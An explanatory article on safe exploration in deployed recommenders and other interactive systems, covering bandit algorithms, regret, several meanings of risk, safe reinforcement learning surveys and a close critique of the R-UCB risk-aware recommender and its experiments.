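# Safe exploration in deployed interactive systems, and what risk-aware reinforcement learning offers it

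## What does it mean for a deployed system to explore?

A deployed interactive system is software that repeatedly chooses something to show a person or do for them, observes the response, and uses it in later choices. Many recommenders, health apps, chatbots and coding assistants work this way. Such a system exploits when it chooses the action that looks best on present knowledge, and explores when it chooses a different action partly to learn what that action does. Safe exploration is the problem of exploring without seriously harming the people subject to it. Most proposed answers come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical feedback on its actions.

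According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the problem's original application was the design of "ethical" medical trials, meant to produce useful data while doing as little harm as possible to the patients. The prominent modern uses are on the web, where software picks headlines, advertisements, search results and films.

### Why repeating what has worked is not enough

Consider a site that recommends one of three articles to each arriving visitor and records whether the visitor clicks. It has shown article A a thousand times and got 600 clicks, and article B a thousand times for 400 clicks. Article C is new, with two clicks from five showings. (The figures are those of a worked example by Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*.)

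A greedy rule, which only exploits, shows A to the next visitor because A's observed click rate is 60 per cent and C's is 40. It will almost certainly show A to everyone after that too. Each showing improves the estimate for A but adds no information about C. Five showings are weak evidence, because an article with a true click rate of 70 per cent gets two clicks or fewer from five visitors about one time in six. If C is such an article, the site loses one click for every ten visitors for as long as it runs, and its operators cannot detect the loss from its records.

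The greedy rule can fail because the site sees only how each visitor responds to the article it shows. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, point out that the rule would work if the site could also see how each visitor would have responded to the other articles. In their example of a failure, one option always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 1 three times in four and 0 otherwise. In a quarter of runs, a greedy rule that starts by trying each option once will get 0 from the better one and never try it again.

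The case for exploration is strong but not universal. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that, at least when the number of possible reward patterns is finite, a greedy rule can get stuck for good exactly when a "decoy" exists. A decoy is a possible set of click rates that matches the true rate for some inferior article but makes that article the best. However often the site shows that article, the results fit the decoy and the true rates equally well. Decoys usually exist when the articles are unrelated to one another. When the system knows something about each visitor, the greedy rule can succeed without deliberate trials if visitors are varied enough and lessons from one kind of visitor carry over to others in a simple way, and some large experiments have found it performing well.

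Users sometimes have a reason to explore on their own. Someone who prompts an image generator four times and keeps the best picture, for example, has a reason to try different prompts. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) modelled a stream of such users, each making a few choices in a row and seeing the results of everyone before them. They proved that with two options, and any fixed number of choices per user, there is always some chance that the users collectively give up on the better option and stay with the worse one. That chance may be small, and the model is very stylised because its users reason like perfect statisticians, but the result suggests that a platform cannot simply count on its users' curiosity.

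### Bandits, policies, reward and regret

The three-article site is an example of a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among actions, or "arms", and observes only the outcome of the action it chose. Its choices do not change the situations it faces later. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine, because the problem resembles that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

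In a contextual bandit, the system also sees information about the user or situation before each choice. The front page of Yahoo was an early large example. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes how human editors refreshed a pool of articles every hour and the software picked one for the main position, given features of the visitor such as age and gender. No single article is best for everybody, so the system looks for a good policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, part of a policy might be to show visitors under 30 a sports article with probability 0.9 and a politics article otherwise.

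The reward signal is the measured quantity the system learns to increase. In Slivkins's examples, it is a click for a news site, advertising revenue for a site that chooses which ad to display, and a health outcome for a medical trial. Only the health outcome is clearly a benefit to the person involved. A click may or may not come with a benefit to the user, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

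Regret is the reward lost, over a stretch of time, compared with always taking the best action. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action and $\mu(a_t)$ the average reward of the action taken at round $t$, then regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose C's true click rate is 70 per cent and A's is 60. Each showing of A then adds 0.1 to the regret, so a greedy site that never leaves A has a regret of 1,000 clicks after 10,000 visitors and 10,000 clicks after 100,000. Researchers consider this linear growth a failure. They want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Regret is measured in units of the reward signal, so a guarantee of low regret on a news site applies only to clicks.

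### Three standard rules

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest remedy. With probability epsilon, the system picks an action uniformly at random. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best average so far. If epsilon is 0.1, the next visitor has about a 93 per cent chance of seeing A and a 3 per cent chance each of seeing B or C. The trials of B are almost entirely wasted, because a thousand showings have already established that B is worse than A.

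The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, directs its trials better. A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit on an unknown average that holds with a stated probability. The rule computes an upper limit for each action and takes the action whose limit is highest, so an action can win either because it has done well or because the system knows little about it. In the standard version, UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced for rewards between 0 and 1, the limit for action $i$ is

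$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the action's average reward so far, $n_i$ the number of times the system has taken it, and $t$ the number of choices so far in total. For any given number of trials, the chance that the true average lies above this limit is at most $t^{-4}$.

On the three-article site, $t$ is 2,005. The square-root bonus is 0.12 for A and for B, and 1.74 for C. Adding the averages gives 0.72 for A, 0.52 for B and 2.14 for C, so UCB1 shows C. C's total exceeds 1, the highest possible click rate, because five showings establish so little. If 40 per cent of visitors kept clicking on C, the rule would show it to roughly the next 140 people in a row before the bonus shrank enough for A to return. The site would lose about 28 clicks in finding out that C is no better than A.

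Thompson sampling was proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. It keeps a probability distribution over each article's possible click rates, draws one rate at random from each distribution, and shows the article with the highest draw. The chance of showing an article therefore equals the probability, given the data, that it has the highest click rate. Russo and colleagues give these probabilities as 0.82 for article A, about zero for B and 0.18 for C.

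| Rule | Chance that the next visitor sees A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| UCB1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |

After the same five showings of C, the system therefore treats the next visitor very differently depending on its algorithm, which the visitor never sees.

The rules also differ in regret, the reward they give up over the long run. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed epsilon never stops making random choices, so its regret grows linearly, as Auer and colleagues note. Shrinking epsilon on a suitable schedule reduces the worst-case regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$, and UCB reduces it to about $\sqrt{T}$. For a million visitors ($T = 10^6$), those are 10,000 and 1,000 lost clicks, ignoring constants and logarithms, which are not negligible in practice.

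Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that any rule that does well whatever the true averages are must keep trying the inferior actions, and that the number of these trials grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Better algorithms need fewer trials, but none can learn reliably without any.

### Three ways a live system explores

The rules above vary single choices, usually at random. Yahoo used the simplest version, setting aside a "random bucket" of visits in which the software picked the article from the pool at random. More refined versions are now in ordinary commercial use. Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the companies with documented deployments of one recent family of contextual bandit rules. Russo and colleagues list Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe as users of Thompson sampling.

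An A/B test works on whole groups. The operator randomly assigns users to an existing version of the product or a new one, keeps the assignment fixed for a set period, compares the averages, and then gives everyone the better-performing version. This is close to the bandit scheme Slivkins calls Explore-First, which tries each action a set number of times and afterwards only exploits. Slivkins calls its performance during the trial phase "just terrible". The basic scheme performs badly in that phase because the split stays fixed however badly one version is doing, but the fixed split also gives the operator a clean comparison. The new version may also differ from the old in hundreds of individual choices, all of which the test group receives together.

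Releasing a retrained model is the least obvious case of exploration. Russo and colleagues describe a recommender that makes recommendations from past data, with the outcomes added to the data for the next round. Suppose the operator trains a new model on that data and switches all users to it. The new model may contain no randomness and may always choose the option it estimates to be best. But the operator has seen how users respond to the old model and not to the new one, so the release is a trial of one policy against another. It fits the definition of exploration somewhat loosely, since the operator usually expects an improvement and may not think of the release as an experiment. It is also a poor experiment, because without a group still on the old model, a change in users' behaviour could have many causes.

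In all three cases, most of the benefit of a trial goes to people other than the one who undergoes it. A commuter who tries a new route to work takes the risk and gets the benefit, but a visitor who is shown article C gets an article they are, on present knowledge, less likely to want, while the operator gets the information and later visitors get a better choice of article. Someone who comes back often will share in some of that later benefit. Slivkins and colleagues count this among the practical obstacles to exploration, which can be "wasteful and risky for the current user", and the burden may seem unfair when the benefits go mainly to others. Regret adds up everyone's losses, so the same total can be shared very unequally.

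### When an action changes the next situation

In a bandit problem, an action affects later choices only through what the system learns from it. What the site shows one visitor does not change who arrives next or what they would respond to. In full reinforcement learning, each action can also change the situation in which the system makes its next choice, and the aim is to maximise reward over the whole sequence.

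Dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, illustrates the difference between a bandit problem and a reinforcement learning problem. The right dose varies widely between patients, and *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (Bouneffouf and Rish, 2019) describes work that treats the choice of the first dose as a contextual bandit. The patient's characteristics are the context, the dose is the action, and there is one decision per patient. But physicians then adjust the dose over several weeks, and each dose affects the patient's condition when the next is chosen. The survey notes that healthcare applications of bandits seem to assume the patient's state doesn't change in this way, and that where it does, reinforcement learning would be the better model.

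Many deployed systems fall near the boundary between bandit problems and full reinforcement learning. A recommender that shows an infuriating headline may gain a click today and lose the reader next month. A bandit algorithm would count the click but not the later loss of the reader. In a chatbot conversation, nearly every reply affects what the user writes next.

Exploration is harder in this setting because a system may have to make a series of choices that look poor at the time before it reaches the situation it needs to learn about. If there are three possible actions at each step and a good outcome requires one particular sequence of ten, purely random choice finds it about once in 59,000 attempts. Foster and Rakhlin regard the theory of exploration for single decisions as essentially complete, at least for worst-case questions. For problems with many steps, they see open questions about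 how much deliberate exploration matters in practice and what part it will play in systems that start from a powerful pre-trained model.

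## Which exploratory actions count as risky?

Most exploratory actions in a deployed system do negligible harm. For example, someone shown an article they don't care for scrolls past it. The difficulty is identifying in advance the few trials that could seriously hurt someone.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, put this difficulty on the agenda of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Reinforcement learning researchers had already worked on safe exploration for years, and the paper calls it arguably the most studied of the problems it discusses. Its example is a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. The person needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer, but epsilon-greedy exploration uses none of that knowledge because it explores at random.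 More sophisticated exploration can be worse, since consistently following a bad plan may do more damage than taking scattered random actions. The same concern applies to releasing a retrained model, because every user gets the same new policy.

A person could approve dangerous trials beforehand, but a system may explore too often or too fast for anyone to check every trial. The system therefore has to identify which trials are risky enough to need approval, and this requires a measure of risk. Researchers have used "risk" to mean at least five different things.

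### Five meanings of "risk"

An action can be risky because its outcome varies. Suppose a navigation app has data on thousands of trips along a shortcut that takes 20 minutes on most days but an hour on one day in ten, when a level crossing closes. More data will not remove the delay. Researchers call this uncertainty, which comes from chance, aleatoric uncertainty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) says that many works use "risk" in this sense, because even the policy with the best average can do badly on some occasions.

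An action can also be risky because the system does not know what the action will cause, as when a recipe app recommends a soup no user has rated. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more trials reduce it. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, based an algorithm on this kind of risk. It starts with a baseline policy, an existing way of acting that is safe but mediocre, and stores the situations that policy encounters. For each new situation, it measures the distance to the nearest stored one. If the distance is below a threshold, the risk is 0 and the algorithm tries small random changes to the usual action. Otherwise, the risk is 1 and the baseline policy takes over. García and Fernández later noted that this switch from 0 to 1 may come too late to prevent damage, and replaced it with a risk that rises gradually.

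In work on recommenders, the risk may lie in the user's situation. Bouneffouf (2014), in *Freshness-Aware Thompson Sampling*, defines risk as "the possibility to disturb or to upset the user". A suggestion that a person would ignore at home may be a nuisance during a meeting with a client. Situation risk is how much a bad action, whichever it is, would matter to the user at that moment. In the earlier *R-UCB*, Bouneffouf complained that reinforcement learning research left out such situations, and presented an algorithm that adjusts exploration to them.

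An action is irreversible if it leaves no way back to earlier, acceptable states. For example, a coding assistant that tries an unfamiliar command may delete a folder that has no backup. A bad edit to a file with a saved history is reversible, because the programmer can restore the old version in seconds. The standard example of irreversibility in the research literature is a helicopter crash, from which the helicopter cannot recover on its own.

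Finally, an action may leave a particular person worse off than the usual treatment would have. Suppose a health app replaces its gentle reminders with strict ones. Most users walk more, but a user with a bad knee gives up walking altogether. The harm rate is the share of people who do worse under an action than they would have done under a reference action.

| Sense of risk | What it measures | Data it needs | Methods that address it |
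|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome varies | The spread of an action's outcomes, or how bad the worst of them are | Many outcomes of the same action, including rare bad ones | Risk-averse objectives |
| The system does not know the outcome | How wrong the present estimate could be | The number and results of past trials of this action or similar ones | Confidence bounds on each action's safety, a baseline policy to fall back on, learning from past records |
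| The situation is delicate | How much a bad action would matter to this user now | Place, time, company or health, and a judgement of what is at stake | Exploring less in delicate situations |
| The effect cannot be undone | Whether acceptable states remain within reach | A model of what follows each action | Sequential learning that keeps to recoverable actions |
| This person does worse than usual | The gap between this person's outcome and their outcome under the usual treatment | Outcomes of comparable people under both treatments, plus assumptions, because nobody undergoes both at once | Limits on the harm rate; baseline constraints, but only for averages |

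### Why one measure cannot stand in for another

The short cut is well understood but its outcomes vary widely, while the soup is unknown but harmless for most people. A system that measured risk only by variability would avoid the short cut but might never count the soup as risky. Measuring risk only by ignorance would have the opposite effect.

Ignorance is an especially awkward measure of risk because some exploration rules favour actions that have rarely been tried. The upper confidence bound rule showed article C to the next visitor because C had only five showings. García and Fernández's algorithm would respond to the same lack of experience by returning to the baseline. Each policy makes sense in its own setting, since five unclicked headlines do a news site very little harm, while five unfamiliar manoeuvres could destroy a helicopter. Neither rule contains a term for how bad the unknown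 outcome might be, so a designer has to judge that when choosing the rule.

Variability and harm to individuals are also easy to confuse. Suppose a health app's usual message gets every user to walk for 10 minutes a day, and a new message raises the average to 12. The new message might get four-fifths of users to walk for 15 minutes every day and the rest not to walk at all, or it might get every user to walk for 15 minutes on a random four-fifths of days and not at all on the others. The pooled daily figures have the same average and variance in both cases. Over 30 days, however, a fifth of users walk less in total than before in the first case, but only about one in 40 do in the second. An operator who does not link the daily figures to individual users cannot tell which has happened.

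A policy can have low variance even if it almost always fails. García and Fernández's survey reproduces an example by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki in which a learning system, called an agent, moves around a grid. Some squares are goals and others are "error states", dangerous places that end the run. With probability 0.21, the agent slips in a direction it did not choose. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. A policy that heads straight for the error states has no higher variance than one that heads straight for the goals. With these rewards, for example, a policy that succeeds nine times in ten has a variance of 0.09, and one that succeeds once in a hundred has a variance of about 0.01. The worst outcome does not distinguish the policies either, because it is 0 for all of them.

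This example shows a problem with using variance alone. An objective that also rewards a high average would favour the policy that usually reaches a goal, but only because the designer gave the goals a reward. A chatbot that recommended the same wrong dose of a medicine to every user would have consistent results, and its average rating could also be high if users liked the confident answer.

### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

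García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change the objective, which is the quantity the system tries to maximise, and those that keep the objective but change how the system explores. The boundary is not sharp, since a system with a new objective will usually explore differently too.

A worst-case objective ranks policies by their worst possible result. In an example from 1994 that the survey reproduces, one policy has an average total reward of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another gets 310 every time, ignoring a small term that both share. Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks the first policy higher because its average is one unit greater, while a worst-case objective ranks the second higher. The worst-case ranking seems sensible here, but the same objective gives full weight to disasters that may never happen. When Chris Gaskett tested a worst-case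 algorithm on a simulated cliff, it was so pessimistic that its caution could do more harm than good.

Risk-sensitive objectives trade reward against risk. A common form is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\omega \big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the total reward, $\omega$ a measure of risk and $\beta$ the weight that the designer gives it. The choice of $\omega$ matters a great deal. It can be the variance, as in mean-variance objectives, which penalises surprisingly good outcomes as much as surprisingly bad ones. It can also be the probability of ending in an error state. Other objectives look only at the bad tail, for example through conditional value at risk, the average outcome within a stated worst fraction of cases.

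Constrained objectives maximise average reward among the policies that respect a stated limit, such as a maximum expected cost. The New York State Department of Taxation and Finance deployed such a system to optimise tax collection under legal, business and resource constraints. García and Fernández consider constraints a natural approach to safe exploration, but they warn that the result depends on choosing the right threshold. They also note that limits on the average or variance of the total reward do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

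The methods that change exploration mostly bring in outside knowledge. A designer can give the system initial examples, derive a policy from an expert's demonstrations, or provide a human or software teacher who can suggest safer actions during learning. Some systems ask the teacher for help when they reach an unfamiliar situation. In others, the teacher decides when to step in, which requires constant attention, and the same person may intervene in one case but not in a very similar one.

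García and Fernández make a strong case for outside knowledge. A system that learns only from its own trials must visit a dangerous state before it can label it dangerous, so it cannot completely avoid such states. The argument also applies to risk-directed exploration, which estimates risk during learning and steers towards safer actions. One version adds a bonus for actions whose results the system can predict well. Such steering works only once the estimates are roughly right, and the system must first collect the data for them.

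Most of the worst-case and risk-sensitive methods in the survey aim to produce a safe policy by the end of learning, rather than to keep the system safe while it learns. Geibel and Wysotzki's method, for example, has to reach error states repeatedly to learn the probability of reaching them. The survey's examples of such states are helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies. A researcher can repeat crashes in a simulator, but in a deployed system the early failures happen to users, and a policy that becomes safe later doesn't help them.

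### What researchers have mostly studied

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) counts how often researchers used each approach. It covers 72 papers from six digital libraries, published between January 2017 and August 2022, that proposed or extended a method and tested it. Constrained objectives were the most common approach, used in 18 studies, and no paper used a worst-case objective. Overall, the researchers favoured optimising for long-term safety over limiting violations during exploration.

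The same team identified and classified 178 "risk factors" in these papers, meaning dangerous or undesirable features of the environment that an agent should avoid or mitigate.

| Attribute | Number of risk factors |
|---|---|
| Mainly affected | The agent itself 148; objects or surroundings 20; other agents, people or robots 10 |
| Real-world severity | None 67; low 29; medium 45; high 15; fatal 22 |
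| Uncertainty | Lack of knowledge only 90; lack of knowledge and chance 88 |
| Effect on the agent's goal | Reversible 57; some reward lost for good 74; goal out of reach 47 |
| Timing | Immediate 127; delayed 51 |

The figures on who bears the risk are the most relevant to deployed systems. In 83 per cent of cases, the main victim is the agent, for instance a robot that falls into a hole. Only 10 risk factors mainly affect other acting parties, a category that includes robots and other software as well as people. By contrast, the harm that a recommender or a chatbot might do falls almost entirely on others.

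The figures on reversibility also need care, because they rest on definitions that concern the agent's task. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues call an effect "irreversible" if the agent can still reach its goal but with less reward, and "blocking" if it can no longer reach the goal. Driving a chatbot user away for good may fit one of these definitions, but giving harmful advice to a user who keeps coming back may fit neither.

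The search used "safe reinforcement learning" and closely related terms, so it probably missed much of the work on bandits, including work on recommenders. Grid worlds and robot control made up 104 of the 168 experiments, and only two risk factors came from medicine, both about variation in the reward. The counts therefore describe research that calls itself safe reinforcement learning better than they describe what companies do with live products.

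A more recent review, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), calls the constrained approach the prevalent formalism of recent years, which suggests that the preference for constraints has lasted. The review gives no comparable counts and deliberately focuses on constraints, so this is an informed judgement rather than a new measurement. The usual constraint in the work it covers limits the expected total cost over a whole sequence of actions. In medicine, for example, a limit on expected total side effects allows a large dose today if the average stays low, whereas a limit on each dose does not.

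The evidence on safety during learning is more mixed. Kushwaha and colleagues describe methods that check every update to the policy, and others that block or correct a dangerous action before the system takes it. But most of the theoretical results concern the final policy. Safety during learning is much harder to guarantee, and typically requires extra assumptions, such as an initial policy already known to be safe. The 2023 finding still broadly holds for guarantees, although researchers have not ignored the learning period.

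### A working definition for deployed systems

These senses of risk can be combined into one definition. An exploratory action is risky to the extent that it could, given the evidence available beforehand, leave someone materially worse off than the usual action would. The risk is greater when there is little evidence about the harm and when the harm would be hard to undo.

The four parts of the definition are possible harm, uncertainty, an exposed person and reversibility. They correspond to four attributes that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues use (severity, uncertainty, target and interference), except that reversibility concerns the person's life, while interference concerns the agent's goal. Variability matters when some possible outcomes are harmful, and a delicate situation matters because the same mistake does more harm there.

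Harm here means harm to the user, whether or not it appears in the reward signal. Suggesting an untried soup recipe is safe for most users but risky for one with a nut allergy if the app has no list of ingredients. The operator could not tell these cases apart from a click on the recipe. Suggesting a short cut is a minor gamble for someone on the way to a shop but a serious one for someone on the way to hospital, even though the app can estimate the odds equally well in both cases.

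Exploration can endanger people who don't use the system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) uses self-driving cars as its example of exploration in public. Their makers advertise that they fine-tune their algorithms on data from cars already on the road, where pedestrians are exposed to the danger without having chosen the product. In the two accidents that the paper discusses, the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings on probable cause centred on inadequate safety measures rather than on the technical failures themselves. The possible harm from an exploratory action therefore depends partly on the safety measures around it. For example, a human driver who can take over makes an experimental manoeuvre less risky only if that driver is paying attention.

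## Does exploring less in delicate situations protect the user?

A system can limit the harm from exploration by exploring less when situation risk is high, as when someone opens a work app during a client meeting. Bouneffouf, Bouzeghoub and Gancarski (2013) built the R-UCB algorithm on this idea in *Risk-Aware Recommender Systems*. Bouneffouf extended it in 2014 and later presented a conference version, *Contextual bandit algorithm for risk-aware recommender systems* (Bouneffouf, 2016).

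One objection to earlier reinforcement learning is that it usually measured risk by the variance of the rewards, which misses the risk in the user's situation. The click rate during client meetings may be steady, for instance, but a meeting is still a bad time for an irrelevant suggestion. *Context-Based Information Retrieval in Risky Environment* (Bouneffouf, 2014) adds the idea of a critical situation, such as a professional meeting, in which the user needs the best information available because they cannot be disturbed. The harm is fairly mild, mostly time lost on an uninteresting document.

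R-UCB reduces the number of random trials in the situations it classifies as delicate. The experiments measured clicks, documents opened and reading time, so they don't show whether users were disturbed any less.

### How R-UCB sets the amount of exploration

R-UCB describes a situation by place, time and company, for example Paris, a workday and a finance client. Each value is a concept in an ontology, here a tree from general concepts to specific ones. The similarity of two concepts is twice the depth of their nearest shared ancestor, divided by the sum of their own depths. If Paris and Roubaix are both directly under France, and France is directly under the root, their similarity is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67. The similarity of two situations is the average of their similarities in place, time and company.

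When a user opens the app, the system finds the most similar past situation and uses the documents it recommended then as candidates. For each place in the new list, it picks a candidate at random with probability epsilon, and otherwise picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound. R-UCB introduces an epsilon that depends on the situation's risk, $R$, which combines three estimates in the 2014 version.

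The first estimate comes from clicks, on the assumption that users click very little in risky situations. Let $c$ be the click rate in the situation, and let $v$ be the average click rate over all situations minus twice its spread. The estimate is then

$$R_v = 1 - \frac{c - v}{1 - v} \quad \text{if } c > v, \qquad R_v = 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the average click rate is 0.4 and the spread is 0.1, so $v$ is 0.2. A situation with a click rate of 0.2 or less gets the maximum risk of 1, and one with a click rate of 0.8 gets 0.25. The formula works badly where clicks are rare. If the average is 0.05 and the spread is 0.01, an average situation gets a risk of 0.98, and one with twice that click rate still gets 0.93.

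The second estimate, $R_c$, is a weighted combination of risk levels that an expert has assigned to concepts such as "client" or "holiday". Place, time or company gets more weight if its risk level tends to be high in the known critical situations.

The third estimate, $R_m$, is based on how similar the present situation is to the most typical of those critical situations. If the similarity is at least a threshold $B$, the risk is 1. Otherwise, the risk is $1 - B$ plus the similarity. Bouneffouf set $B$ at 0.7, so a situation with a similarity of 0.5 gets a risk of 0.8, and no situation gets less than 0.3. Because the comparison uses only one typical case, a situation that closely resembles a less typical critical one can score too low.

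The overall risk is a weighted sum,

$$R = \lambda_v R_v + \lambda_c R_c + \lambda_m R_m,$$

with weights chosen in an offline evaluation. Epsilon then falls in a straight line as the risk rises:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{max} - R\,(\epsilon_{max} - \epsilon_{min}).$$

With the paper's limits of 0.5 and 0.1, a situation with a risk of 0.2 gets an epsilon of 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.42. The table shows the effect on a list of ten documents.

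| Situation risk $R$ | Epsilon | Random picks expected in a list of ten | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5 | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 4.2 | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 3 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 65% |

The 2013 version had no click estimate, and its formula subtracted $R(1 - \epsilon_{min})$. With the same limits, this formula gives a negative exploration probability whenever the risk is above 0.56, although the algorithm switched to a fixed probability of 0.1 once the risk passed a separate threshold.

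### Why critical situations still get random picks

Even at the maximum risk, the system picks about one document in ten at random. This seems inconsistent with Bouneffouf's definition of a critical situation as one in which the system must "exclusively" exploit.

Bouneffouf replies that some random exploration is indispensable, because without it the choice of documents for critical situations would get worse. This is the argument against the greedy rule, applied to one kind of situation. It supports some exploration, but it doesn't show that 0.1 is the right amount. Bouneffouf chose both limits by running the algorithm with different values of epsilon on a sample of critical situations and comparing click rates. Below 0.1 the system missed interesting documents, and above 0.5 it wasted too many recommendations. The comparison didn't take into account the harm of disturbing someone.

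How much a system needs to explore in critical situations depends on how much of what it learns in other situations still applies. *Adaptive Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff for Opportunistic Bandits* (Wu, Guo and Liu, 2017) studies the case where all of it applies. The best action is always the same, but the harm from a mistake varies, and the system knows how large it would be before acting. In one example, a mobile network learns which settings work best, and a bad setting matters less when there is little traffic. The paper's algorithm, AdaUCB, multiplies the uncertainty bonus in the upper confidence bound by $\sqrt{1 - \tilde{L}}$, where $\tilde{L}$ is the harm from a mistake on a scale from 0 to 1. When $\tilde{L}$ is 1, the bonus disappears and the system only exploits.

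They proved that this lowers regret when each mistake is weighted by how serious it is. In the simplest case they analyse, low-stakes and high-stakes moments alternate and each action always gives the same reward. If a mistake is weighted 0.1 in a low-stakes moment and 0.9 in a high-stakes one, AdaUCB's long-run regret is at most about a fifth of what they estimate for ordinary UCB. Trials in the low-stakes moments provide enough information for good decisions in the high-stakes ones.

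This result supports the basic idea behind R-UCB, but recommenders don't meet its conditions very well. The best document for a client meeting is probably not the best one for a Sunday at home, and R-UCB relies on a guess about how much a mistake would matter. Guo, Wang and Liu (2019) relaxed the first condition in *AdaLinUCB*, which lets the best action depend on the context as long as the expected reward is a linear function of the context. They also proved a regret bound with a smaller coefficient than the standard algorithm's. However, information about how much a mistake would matter still has to come from outside the algorithm.

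For the 2013 version of R-UCB, Bouneffouf and colleagues also assumed that documents popular in the most similar non-critical situation would be fairly safe to try in a critical one. They called this "safety exploration". As printed, however, the algorithm hardly ever does it. It draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 and makes a safe trial only if the second is at most 0.1 and the first is no greater than the second, which happens 0.5 per cent of the time. In another 9.5 per cent of cases it picks a document at random. The condition may be a misprint, but the 2014 version dropped the safe trials and kept the random ones.

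R-UCB therefore limits how often it recommends a random document but does little to screen which one. It draws from documents it has recommended before in a similar situation, which narrows the choice somewhat, but the draw doesn't take into account how users responded to them.

R-UCB's non-random picks also involve some exploration. For these, it chooses the document with the highest upper confidence bound, which favours rarely shown documents, so in a client meeting it could fill several of the other nine places with little-tried ones. AdaUCB avoids this because it shrinks the uncertainty bonus itself.

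Showing one random document in ten may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a wasted minute, but that rate of random choices would not be acceptable in a chatbot talking to someone in a crisis. Bouneffouf and colleagues suggest that in healthcare the expert's risk levels should count for more than similarity. That changes only the estimate of the risk and leaves the minimum exploration rate of 0.1 in place.

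### What the experiments measured

The data came from a software company whose mobile app, Nomalys, gave professionals access to their firm's documents. Over two months, the company recorded 356,738 situations and about 5.5 million entries on what users opened and for how long. Bouneffouf applied the risk score to these situations and classed 43 per cent as risky. The highest scores went mostly to situations in the office, followed by business lunches, time at home and holidays.

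An offline test then ran several algorithms on 100,000 of these cases. R-UCB's average click rate was about twice that of a baseline that never explored. The runner-up, VDBE-UCB, averaged about 1.5 times the baseline's rate.

VDBE-UCB adjusts exploration to the system's uncertainty, exploring a lot while its estimates of the actions' values are fluctuating and less as they settle. *Robust Exploration/Exploitation Trade-Offs in Safety-Critical Applications* (2012), by Michel Tokic, Holger Voos and colleagues, tested a variant of the underlying method, VDBE, for service robots that start with no knowledge of their surroundings. They found it more suitable than epsilon-greedy for such uses because its performance in unexpected situations depended less on the exact setting of its exploration parameter. But VDBE does not account for how much a mistake would matter to the user. It would explore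 heavily in a salesperson's first meeting with a new kind of client because the situation is unfamiliar, while R-UCB would explore less if it identified the meeting as critical.

R-UCB's lead in the offline test was widest in the riskiest situations. This is the best evidence for the method, because at those risk levels its epsilon is between 0.1 and 0.18, and it still did better than an algorithm with a fixed epsilon of 0.1. Bouneffouf attributes the lead to R-UCB having already found good documents through trials in relaxed situations. That is plausible and fits the theory of Wu and colleagues, but the test measured only clicks.

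The online test randomly split 3,000 Nomalys users into three groups. Nobody received recommendations in the first week. In the second week, one group got R-UCB, another VDBE-UCB, and the third EG-UCB, which favours values of epsilon that have led to clicks. The test measured how many previously unseen documents each person used.

| Group | New documents used, week 1 | New documents used, week 2 | Of these, recommended before use |
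|---|---|---|---|
| R-UCB | 17.12 | 29 | 6.3 |
| VDBE-UCB | 16.31 | 23.21 | 4.7 |
| EG-UCB | 16.63 | 22.12 | 4.3 |

The R-UCB group used about 5.8 more new documents in the second week than the VDBE-UCB group, but only 1.6 of these had appeared in the recommendations. Bouneffouf believes that users found most of the others through the system's exploration, as an unintended benefit. This may be true, but the figures don't show how users found them. Every group received recommendations in the second week, so the rise from the first week could also have other causes. The comparison between groups is more reliable because users were split at random.

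This measure can't show whether R-UCB protected anyone, because it would count a salesperson opening an irrelevant new document in front of a client as a success. The time users spent on each document hardly differed between the groups, so it doesn't suggest that R-UCB's recommendations were worse or that they disturbed users less.

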